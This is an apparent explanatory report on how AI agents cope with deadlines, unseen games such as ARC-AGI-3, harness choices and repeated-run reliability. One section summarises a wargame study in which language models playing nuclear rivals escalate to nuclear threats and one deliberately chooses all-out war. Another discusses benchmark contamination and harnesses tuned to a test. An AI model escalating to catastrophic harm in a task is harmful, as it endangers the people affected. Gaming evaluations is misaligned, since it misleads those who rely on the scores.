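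Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began a software update that gives cars information about regional power outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". Sending the same information to the whole fleet is more efficient than answering each car separately, but cars will sometimes proceed where they used to request help. Waymo's account omits the number of stalled cars and the length of the delays, so it is hard to judge how much disruption the old caution caused, or how much extra risk would be worth accepting to avoid it.

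A car also needs a fallback for when nobody answers. It could, for example, request confirmation while it still has room to pull over, and park itself if no reply comes within a set time.

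## Deciding before time runs out

A car loses time whether it waits for a remote operator or works out an answer itself. Developers mostly train and test language-model agents on tasks where the second delay does no harm, because nothing changes while the agent reasons.

### Answers to a situation that has passed

In the usual training loop, the environment moves to its next state only after the agent returns an action. In a real-time loop, it moves on at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent has finished reasoning. If no action is ready, the software uses a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

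A language model generates text at a fairly steady speed, so the length of its reasoning determines the delay. At 64 tokens a second, 640 tokens take 10 seconds, and a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres in that time. Suppose the car first detects the cones on the ramp from 100 metres away. Firm braking takes about 64 metres, which leaves 36 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the model to decide. In that time it can generate about 76 tokens, or a few sentences.

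A slow agent can fail by not acting in time or by acting on an outdated observation. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case the *stale-state problem*. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the game Snake. A model chose to turn left, which was safe in the position it had observed, but it took 824 milliseconds to reply. The snake moves every 667 milliseconds, so it had gone further down the board by the time the turn took effect, and it hit a deadly object.

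### How current models do against the clock

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 30 web tasks and 20 games that keep running while the model thinks. In one web task, the agent has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600, and in one game, it has to steer a snake to five apples. Most models received one screenshot a second, with a list of clickable elements.

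The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 44% of the tasks in its best run. Its pass^3, the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts, was 36%.

The researchers ran six of the models under three clocks to measure how much of the difficulty came from time pressure. The *paused clock* stops while the model thinks. The *wall clock* runs in real time, so a slow server counts against the model. The *token clock* advances one second for every 64 tokens the model generates, regardless of server speed. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 solved 70% of tasks with the clock paused, 30% under the token clock and 14% in real time. Its score fell 56 points from the paused clock to real time, and it lost 40 of those points even when the delay depended only on how much it wrote.

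Speed alone is not enough. OpenAI Decisions, a model that picks from a list of options, took 1.1 seconds per decision and solved about 9% of tasks, while GPT-6 Astra took about 4 seconds and averaged 43%.

Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra sort 2,326 of the real-time failures, including its own, by their main cause. It put 41% down to poor handling of time:

- *Thinking for too long (19%).* In a board game with a 10-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit but kept rechecking coordinates. Its first move took 12.5 seconds.
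- *Acting when it should wait, or waiting when it should act (13%).* In a driving game, GPT-6 Astra detected a gap in the road with clear pavement beside it, waited one second and crashed.
- *Missing a change (9%).* GPT-5.6 Sol correctly closed bookings for two cancelled cruises. An update then reopened one of them, and the model moved on without closing it again.

Most of the other failures were unfinished tasks, mistakes in operating the interface or ordinary errors of understanding and logic.

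Tang and colleagues also had 27 people try the tasks with a mouse and keyboard. In games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best agent. On web tasks, people succeeded 7.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average and agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds, a gap that matters most when an obstacle is approaching. The web tasks depended more on applying detailed rules quickly. Participants could read the instructions beforehand without a time limit, but they were new to the tasks, so 7.3% probably understates what a practised booking clerk could do.

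### A fast process and a slow one

The simplest way to meet a deadline is to use a *reactive* agent, which does little or no reasoning and answers within each interval. A *planning* agent reasons for as long as it needs and then carries out several steps. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in three games, scored from 0 to 1: crossing a busy road, Snake, and cooking with a partner.

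The reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in hard ones. The planning agent averaged 0.92 when it could write 32,000 tokens between updates, but only 0.05 when it could write 4,000. In one game of Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three moves later. The planning agent worked out that the apple was a trap, but it was still reasoning about a position from two steps earlier.

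In one comparison, a reasoning model that was cut off when its time ran out did much worse than a model that answers without long reasoning, scoring 0.01 against 0.39.

Wen and colleagues' own design, AgileThinker, runs the slow and fast processes at the same time. The slow process reasons without interruption. Towards the end of each interval, the fast process reads the latest observation and whatever the slow process has written so far, then chooses an action, so it can use a plan that is still unfinished. AgileThinker scored 0.50 in the hard games and 0.58 at the highest time pressure.

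The designer still has to decide how much of each interval the fast process gets. With only 500 tokens, it had no time to use the plan. It did best with about as many tokens as it would naturally write, roughly 5,000 in the road game and 2,000 in the other two.

AgileThinker kept its lead when the researchers measured real time instead of tokens, but in that test the games moved once every six minutes. Waymo's cars divide the work in a similar way but have to react in a fraction of a second, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the division works on a road.

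### A cached plan with a monitor

An agent can also think once and keep the result as long as it stays valid. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this on agents that rescue objects from simulated fires, floods and high winds. They scored each agent by the share of the objects' total value it saved.

The simulator normally pauses while a model chooses an action. When the researchers kept it running, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score in the fires fell from 0.77 to 0.10, while a simple rule-based agent's went from 0.33 to 0.35. Across all three hazards, GPT-3.5 then scored highest among the plain language-model agents, at 0.25, compared with 0.21 for GPT-5. GPT-3.5 is much older, but it took only 2.5 seconds per decision.

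In Zheng and colleagues' design, a model writes an ordered list of objects to fetch, and the agent works through the list without consulting the model again. Software measures how much the scene has changed since the plan was made, using a weighted sum of the time passed, the agent's movement, changes to the objects and the spread of the hazard. If the total reaches a threshold, the agent discards the plan and makes a new one. A second model checks the current action in the background and interrupts only if another action would be better, for instance because the path is blocked.

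| Agent | Share of value saved | Delay before each action | Actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.19 | 0 s | 26 |
| GPT-3.5, consulted for every decision | 0.25 | 2.54 s | 11 |
| Rules with a monitor | 0.37 | 0 s | 27 |
| Cached plan | 0.40 | 0.40 s | 20 |
| Cached plan with a monitor | 0.44 | 0.38 s | 25 |

The monitor raised the rules' score by 0.18 but the plan's by only 0.04, as the plan already put the objects in a sensible order. Some of the advantage over plain GPT-3.5 may come from training rather than the design. The monitor was GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on GPT-5's demonstrations, and similar fine-tuning alone raised the plain agent's score from 0.25 to 0.35. The test also put slow models at a disadvantage, because the agent stood still while it waited for an answer. A real robot might be able to continue its last movement.

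### Preparing lessons between attempts

A plan for one fire is useless in the next, but a slow model can also prepare lessons that apply to many episodes. Pan and colleagues tried this on a separate benchmark, also named RealtimeBench, which has 180 tasks in six kinds of game. When the games paused while the models responded, GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat Jev, which took half a second, in five of the six kinds. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.51 out of 100 and Jev scored 13.51.

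In their method, Jev plays alone. Between games, the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, studies Jev's failures, tries other moves from saved positions with the game paused or slowed, and writes short instructions, such as to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev then plays at full speed using the draft instructions, and GPT-6.1-sol revises them. New instructions replace the old ones only if they raise the score on separate validation tasks.

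After two rounds, Jev's score on held-out tasks rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. The gains depended on the practice. In a one-round comparison, practice by both models raised the score to 19.35. Instructions written only from records of failed games, which don't show what another move would have done, left it at 13.08.

The same instructions raised the average scores of three other models, although one got worse at two of the games. The largest gain, from 12.22 to 25.05, came mostly from a single game. Every test used games the instructions were written for. The method also needs situations that someone can replay, so an agent couldn't use it to learn from a real crash.

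### Training under deadlines

The designs so far leave the main model's weights alone and divide the work in a way the designer has chosen. Schneider and colleagues instead trained a small language model to decide for itself how long to think. It played versions of Snake and of Frogger, in which a frog crosses traffic. In each game it trained on three tasks, and the researchers kept a fourth for testing. They set the time pressure by the number of tokens the model could write before the game moved on. The training combined three techniques:

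- *Real-time practice.* The model trains in games that keep running, so it loses reward when it thinks for too long.
- *Observations during reasoning.* Each new state enters the model's context as soon as it occurs, even in the middle of a line of reasoning, so the model can change its mind.
- *Gradual pressure.* Training begins with 1,600 tokens between updates, and the interval shrinks in stages until it reaches the target.

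The table gives the average reward in Snake, where 1 is the maximum. Each row adds one technique to the row above.

| Training | Familiar tasks: 200 tokens | 100 | 50 | Unseen task: 200 tokens | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Real-time practice | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
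| Gradual pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Real-time practice made the largest difference overall. On the familiar tasks, fresh observations helped most when agents had some time to use them, and gradual pressure helped most when they had very little time.

The agents also failed in different ways. On the unseen Frogger task with 50 tokens between updates, the model trained without a clock lost every game because a car hit it while it was thinking. A model with a fixed cap on its reasoning always moved in time, but it made a fatal wrong move in 76% of games and won the other 24%. The model with all three techniques won 69%, and its losses included both kinds of error. With 400 tokens between updates, the capped model did just as well as the model with all three techniques, winning 97% of games compared with 95%.

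Schneider and colleagues also trained a purely reactive agent, which outputs moves without reasoning. Its average reward was 28% lower on the unseen tasks than on the familiar ones, while the worst drop among the agents that reason was 10%. In the familiar Snake tasks, the snake could collect its targets in any order. In the unseen one, it had to eat five numbered items in sequence, and touching a higher number too early ended the game. A reactive agent has only the responses it learned in training, but an agent that reasons can work out what the new rule requires before it moves. Schneider and colleagues suggest much the same explanation but did not test it directly.

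The bottom row of the table fits this explanation. The performance gap between familiar and unseen tasks grows from 0.05 at 200 tokens to 0.17 at 100 and 0.25 at 50, so the fully trained agent also adapts less well when it has less time to reason.

The experiments cover one 4-billion-parameter model in two simple games. Applying time pressure gradually also requires control over how fast the environment runs, so developers would have to do it in a simulator.

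### When more reasoning helps

In Realtime-Bench, Tang and colleagues found that more reasoning helped every model they compared when the clock was paused, but often hurt when the clock kept running while the models reasoned. The table gives the share of tasks solved in one run.

| Clock | Claude Opus 5, low effort | High effort | Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
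| Paused | 62% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Token clock | 44% | 30% | 54% | 34% |
| Real time | 18% | 14% | 28% | 24% |

Each task is worth two points, so the real-time differences could be due to chance, but the drops under the token clock are less likely to be. Exceptions included Kimi K3, which rose from 24% to 36% with more effort under the token clock, and GPT-6 Astra, which did about equally well at either effort setting in real time.

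The case for reasoning looks stronger in Schneider and colleagues' games, where agents that had learned to reason against a clock did at least as well as the reactive agent at every speed. The results probably differ because their model had practised with late answers, whereas an effort setting does not by itself teach a model how much time it has.

*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) measured how a deadline changes the value of reasoning. In a simulated laboratory, Claude Haiku 5.5 decided whether to accept or reject a sample. A correct acceptance earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and a rejection earned about 0. If the answer was late, the system rejected the sample as a safe fallback. Thinking first earned 0.123 points more per decision than answering directly when the model had 60 seconds to answer, but only 0.005 more when it had 2.1 seconds.

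The deadline tended to exclude the better answers. In a further test with 1,200 new decisions, 45% of the answers from the thinking mode arrived within the 2.1-second limit. These were worth 0.05 points on average, compared with 0.25 for the late ones. Nearly all of the on-time answers involved no thinking, because the model can skip it when a case looks easy.

A developer who measures speed and quality separately will therefore expect too much. Suppose half of a model's answers arrive in time and the average answer is worth 0.2. Multiplying the two gives 0.1 per decision. But if the punctual answers are worth 0.05 and the late ones 0.35, the system gets only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. When every answer is valid, the overestimate is

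t(1 − t)(v_late − v_on time)

where t is the share that arrives in time and each v is an average value. In the laboratory test, the simple product was 0.073 and the delivered value 0.023. Comparing only similar cases brought the prediction down to 0.047, still twice the true figure. The overestimate appeared again in a repeat with 300 new decisions, although the finding that direct answers did better overall at 2.1 seconds did not.

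Deadlines reduce scores most on hard decisions because models take longest to make them. Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 2.8 seconds on easy decisions and 7.8 seconds on hard ones, and it got 88% of the hard ones right. With a 2.1-second deadline, no model scored more than 0.044 points per hard decision, out of a possible 0.422. The best model therefore depends on the deadline. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answering directly did best at 2.1 seconds, and a faster, more expensive version of Opus did best at 4 seconds or more.

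Waiting for a shared server can also use up the time. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small open model on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The share of answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4% when the model reasoned first, while all the short, direct answers arrived in time. If a blackout leads a whole fleet to reason about dark traffic signals at once, the cars' requests could queue at a shared server as they did at Waymo's help centre.

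In principle, an agent should keep thinking as long as the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the delay. At the ramp, slowing down early also gives the car more time to decide, since halving its speed doubles the time it takes to cover the same distance.

### When the deadline changes the decision

A deadline can also affect what a model chooses when it has plenty of time to compute. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Nine of the 21 games had no stated deadline, and the other 12 set a turn after which the result was final. Each turn, both sides chose from a list of actions that Payne scored from below zero for concessions to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

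GPT-5.2 changed most between the open-ended games and those with a deadline. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175, a nuclear show of force, to 900, beyond an explicit threat of strategic nuclear attack. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a deadline. Claude escalated to about 850 in both conditions, and its win rate fell from 100% to 33% with a deadline.

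GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it reached that level twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. The actions it had chosen those two times were scored at 950 and 725. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

The design does not isolate the effect of the deadline. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, such as fear of a first strike or the survival of a regime, and a model might escalate for those reasons. There were also few games. Still, the pattern held across several scenarios, and Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time frame as well as the situation.

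GPT-5.2's opponents also relied on experience that no longer applied. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack that turn. Both opponents had accurate records of GPT-5.2's behaviour, but the records came from turns when it still had time to recover.

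## Testing agents in environments they have never seen

Testing how an agent handles a new situation requires a situation that wasn't in its training. With Procgen this was easy to arrange, because the researchers chose the training levels themselves. Language models train on much of the public internet, which includes many benchmarks and discussions of how to solve them, so an outside tester usually can't tell what was in a model's training data.

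### Building games that nobody has played

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games designed to test agents in unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests how efficiently AI systems learn new skills, released it in March 2026 and describes its construction in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses from up to seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the agent to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

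Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", for testing commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and the last 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. Procgen tests an agent on new levels of a game it knows, but here the whole game is new. The hidden games are also harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practice on the public set should help less.

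The designers also had to make sure that a new game was not too similar to an old one. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if each separate solution takes 200 lines, the joint solution would have to take 200 lines or fewer. To rule out lucky wins, they required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although they allowed exceptions for opening levels.

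The foundation also tested people, because a score of zero means little if the game is impossible. Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, without instructions. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate games.

### When the format leaks

A model can recognise a benchmark's format even when the test tasks are kept hidden. In the foundation's earlier puzzles, the model received each coloured cell as a digit. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned the colours or named the benchmark. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material.

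A developer can get around a hidden test set by having a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, checking the answers automatically, and training the model on the reasoning that succeeded. The model may then have practised something close to every hidden puzzle without having seen any of them. The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not, with both earlier versions of the benchmark.

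A model may have been exposed to a benchmark even if it never reveals this through a slip like Gemini's. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes tests on the 25 public games with the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers removed. Even so, a model could recognise a game from how it looks or responds, and two of the models tested, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came out after the games became public. The foundation does not report public-set scores on its official leaderboard. To show how little these scores can mean, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

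### The score

ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent by how few actions it needs. For each completed level,

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number taken by a roughly median performer among the people who finished that level. If h is 10 and the agent takes 100 actions, it earns (10/100)² = 1%. At twice the human count it earns 25%, and an unfinished level earns nothing.

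An agent that beats the human count can earn up to 115% on a level, which can make up for a slower level in the same game. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so the maximum is 100%.

The squaring produces some odd comparisons. An agent that matches the human action count on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one that finishes all five with twice the human count scores 25%. A score of 7.8% could mean that an agent finished everything with about 3.6 times as many actions as a person, or that it finished very little. OpenAI estimated from the official logs of the public games that the average human tester would score 48%, so 100% does not represent average human performance.

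### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table gives scores on the semi-private games. Under the *standard harness*, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. A *provider adapter* also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.50% | |
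| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also found that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on 17 November. The table gives only each model's best score and does not identify the harness, so it is an inference that Opus 5 used the standard harness and that Fable 5.2 got its higher score with an adapter. The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results the foundation announced on 4 December.

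Progress was fast under either harness. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra lost almost 30 points when only the software around it changed.

### What retained reasoning and compaction changed

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to two features of the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes. The model could read what it had done but not the plan behind it, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including early discoveries about the rules.

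OpenAI changed both settings. With *retained reasoning*, earlier thoughts stay in the context. With *compaction*, the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, the two changes together raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, about a threefold gain, and cut the text it generated to a sixth. News reports often compare the 38.3% with the official 7.8%, which makes the gain look fivefold, but the official score came from the harder semi-private games. OpenAI did not publish a separate score for each change.

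GPT-6 Astra's results on the semi-private games suggest why keeping the reasoning helps so much.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
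| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |

More reasoning raised the score by 24 points with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model with the adapter still scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none". An agent that keeps its conclusions and the thinking behind them has less to work out on the next move, so the extra reasoning under the standard harness probably went largely into recovering what the model had already understood.

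Both harnesses let the model keep a memory within a task, so the comparison is between notes and full reasoning. A note tends to hold a conclusion, while the full reasoning also includes rejected ideas and untested guesses. Detailed records also worked better in the earlier experiments where new tasks closely resembled old ones, as successive levels of one game do. But outsiders can't read the reasoning an adapter preserves, so they can't find or correct mistakes in it. A wrong belief can carry over from one level to the next, as it did with the coding agent's stale notes.

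### Keeping experience as a program that can fail

An agent can also keep what it learns in a form that software can check. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the model writes its current understanding of a game as a program that predicts the result of each action. The harness replays the whole history to check the program's predictions. The agent then searches for a plan inside the program, without using up any moves. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

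On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness, where it could already run code and keep notes, and 99.2% in Schema. Exposure to the public games may have inflated both scores. Zeng and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games, removing one part of Schema at a time, and this test is a better guide to which parts matter.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
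| Full system | 72.9% |
| No check against the history | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Prose notes instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stop after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

The largest loss came from letting the agent continue its plan after a wrong prediction. In one game, the agent wrongly assumed that it could use refuelling stations more than once. After the first wrong prediction, it continued its plan for another 42 actions, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a wrong prediction within the same plan. Stopping at the first wrong prediction is a simple safeguard when one wrong step does little harm. It would not help a car that first goes wrong by predicting that a work zone is empty, because that error could already injure someone.

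### Which harness is fair?

In March, the foundation held that a score achieved with a harness built for the benchmark measures the builder's ingenuity. Its main evidence came from hiring researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then testing those harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35.

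*ARC-AGI-3* presents this as proof that gains on seen games do not carry over to unseen ones. The example doesn't quite fit, because TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with. It shows that a hand-made strategy can carry over completely to one new game and not at all to another. That is at least as worrying for anyone judging an agent, because an average over the two games would hide the difference.

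OpenAI replies that no harness is neutral. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, so it argues that a harness that discards the reasoning tests a product nobody uses. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general settings fair if they are open to all users and were not developed for the test, but still rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

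Critics objected more to how people used the adapter's score than to the adapter itself. TNW pointed out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol uses an adapter score for Astra and a standard harness score for Sol. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that rival developers have no access to OpenAI's adapter. Google's model has since been run with an adapter too, but each company's software differs, so differences in adapter scores partly reflect the software. The order of the models can even reverse. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by about two when each model's best score is used.

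ARC Prize now reports both conditions, which seems right because they measure different things. The standard harness gives every model the same tools. Someone about to deploy an agent should test the model and harness they will run, as long as nobody has tuned the harness to the test.

A system tuned to the format can score well. In the foundation's 2026 competition, entrants could prepare specifically for this kind of game. Their systems had to run offline on one graphics processor for nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), and the winning entry still scored 72.56%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower with the standard harness, although the two systems played different sets of hidden games.

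### A second private test

If a high score reflects a general ability to cope with new rules, the agent should also do well in other hidden games. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 17 private puzzle games with 20 levels each. The agent draws a path across a grid from start to goal, and a hidden rule determines which paths count. The harness gives an exact text version of the board, so the agent doesn't have to interpret an image. It also carries the agent's hypotheses about the rule from one level to the next. A run ends when the agent fails a level.

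The scoring closely follows ARC-AGI-3, with five runs of each game. The table compares two OpenAI models released about two months apart.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Witness, first five levels | 23.0% | 27.6% |
| Witness, all 20 levels | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Witness, share of all levels solved | 15% | 23% |
| Witness, games completed | 0 of 85 | 10 of 85 |

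GPT-6 Astra also improved on Witness, but by much less. Claude Fable 5 had the best result on the first five levels, 36.4%, and solved 24% of all levels. The human reference may make the efficiency scores look low because it came from members of the research team, not the public, although those team members had no access to the rules. The choice of human reference can't explain why agents solved so few levels.

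The contrast has several possible explanations. Developers may have prepared their models for games like ARC-AGI-3, which is much better known than Witness. Witness's later levels also require a lot of path planning on large grids, and a failed level ends the run, so an agent can miss most of a game because of one difficult rule. These results don't show how much each factor contributes, but they are a good reason not to treat a near-perfect score on one set of hidden games as a measure of how well an agent handles novelty in general.

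Ning and colleagues also tested whether agents struggled to learn the rules or to apply them, by giving some agents the rules at the start of eight public games. Claude Opus 5's score on the first five levels rose from 59.9% to 97.8%, so nearly all of its difficulty lay in finding the rules. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, improved only from 8.0% to 10.1%, because it could not carry out the task even with the rules. A tester can repeat this comparison in any environment whose rules can be written down. An agent that does much better with the rules needs better ways to experiment or better information, while one that still does poorly needs more skill.

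Another of their experiments shows why contamination is hard to separate from real progress. They trained the small model by reinforcement learning on 22 other Witness games, none of which shared a rule with the private ones. Its score on the private games rose from 2.1% to 5.4%. Some of that increase could come from familiarity with the format, but the model also improved by an average of 4.1 percentage points on four outside benchmarks, so it had apparently learned something more general about finding rules.

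### Where errors cost only moves

The foundation made ARC-AGI-3 turn-based to test reasoning rather than reflexes. The game pauses while the agent thinks, and neither reasoning nor using software tools counts as an action. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its adapter, solved fewer than half of the tasks on Realtime-Bench, which does not pause while the agent thinks.

The score also gives no extra penalty for fatal mistakes. Suppose a level takes a person ten actions. One agent makes a fatal move on its tenth action, starts again and finishes in ten more. Another presses ten harmless wrong keys and then finishes in ten. Both use 20 actions and score 25%. The foundation argues that an agent that takes fewer actions exposes itself to fewer hazards. That is true on average, but an agent that wastes time can still get the same score as one that gets killed. If a car at the closed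 ramp were scored this way, driving through the cones to see what happens would count as one action.

A good player of ARC-AGI-3's games presses unknown keys early, because that is the quickest way to learn what they do. Plaut and colleagues study situations in which learning that way could be catastrophic. ARC-AGI-3 also gives no credit for stopping or asking for help, so an agent that recognised a dangerous experiment and declined it would score lower. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so an agent never has to judge whether a good result was luck.

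Some tests of rule discovery penalize mistakes. In DiG-bench, a set of text games, a wrong answer can take away one of a small number of lives. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on its 21 public games at medium reasoning effort. With a basic harness, the model won 11 games and lost 96 lives, and with Schema it won 19 and lost 34. Counting lost lives records mistakes that the number of wins leaves out, and a tester could count fatal moves in the same way in ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, separately from the action count.

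## Measuring reliability over repeated runs

An average success rate doesn't show how often an agent will succeed at a particular task. Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of their runs on a set of ten tasks. The first always solves the same eight tasks and never the other two. The second solves every task four times in five. A user can learn which two tasks not to give the first agent, but has to check every result from the second.

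| | Always solves eight tasks, never the other two | Solves each task four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Pass^5 (success in all of five attempts) | 80% | 33% |
| Pass@5 (success in at least one of five) | 80% | almost 100% |

*Outcome consistency* is (2p − 1)², averaged over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on one task. Each task's value is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. An agent that fails every task scores 1, so the score means little without the average success rate.

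*Pass^k* is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. For one task it is pᵏ, where p is the agent's chance of success on a single attempt, so the second agent has a 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 chance of completing a given task five times in a row. A tester has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Raising the overall 80% to the fifth power would give 33% for both agents, which is far too low for the first.

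*Pass@k* is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. It suits tasks where failed attempts do no harm and someone can recognise a good one, such as writing code that has thorough tests. It is a poor measure for the car at the closed ramp, which gets only one attempt.

### Pass^k in practice

A tester doesn't know p and must estimate pass^k from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded. The standard estimate is the share of all possible sets of k runs from those n in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.60. Squaring the observed 80% success rate gives 0.64, but Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that squaring overestimates pass^2 on average. If the true success rate is 80%, the true pass^2 is 0.64, but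 the squared observed rate averages 0.67 over many batches of five runs.

Agents solve far more tasks at least once than they solve every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran a strong agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. It solved about 78% of tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and scheduling problems, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once in three runs, but only one all three times.

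Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks. Devstral-2 succeeded in 63.5% of runs and had a pass^5 of 49.1%. If its chance of success had been 63.5% on every task, its pass^5 would have been only about 10%. It must therefore have solved many tasks nearly always and others hardly ever, so it is more like the first agent in the example than the second.

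### Why identical runs differ

A language model normally picks each token, or word fragment, at random from a weighted list. Setting its *temperature* to zero makes it take the most likely token, but small numerical differences in how servers process requests can still change which one that is. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' examples, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

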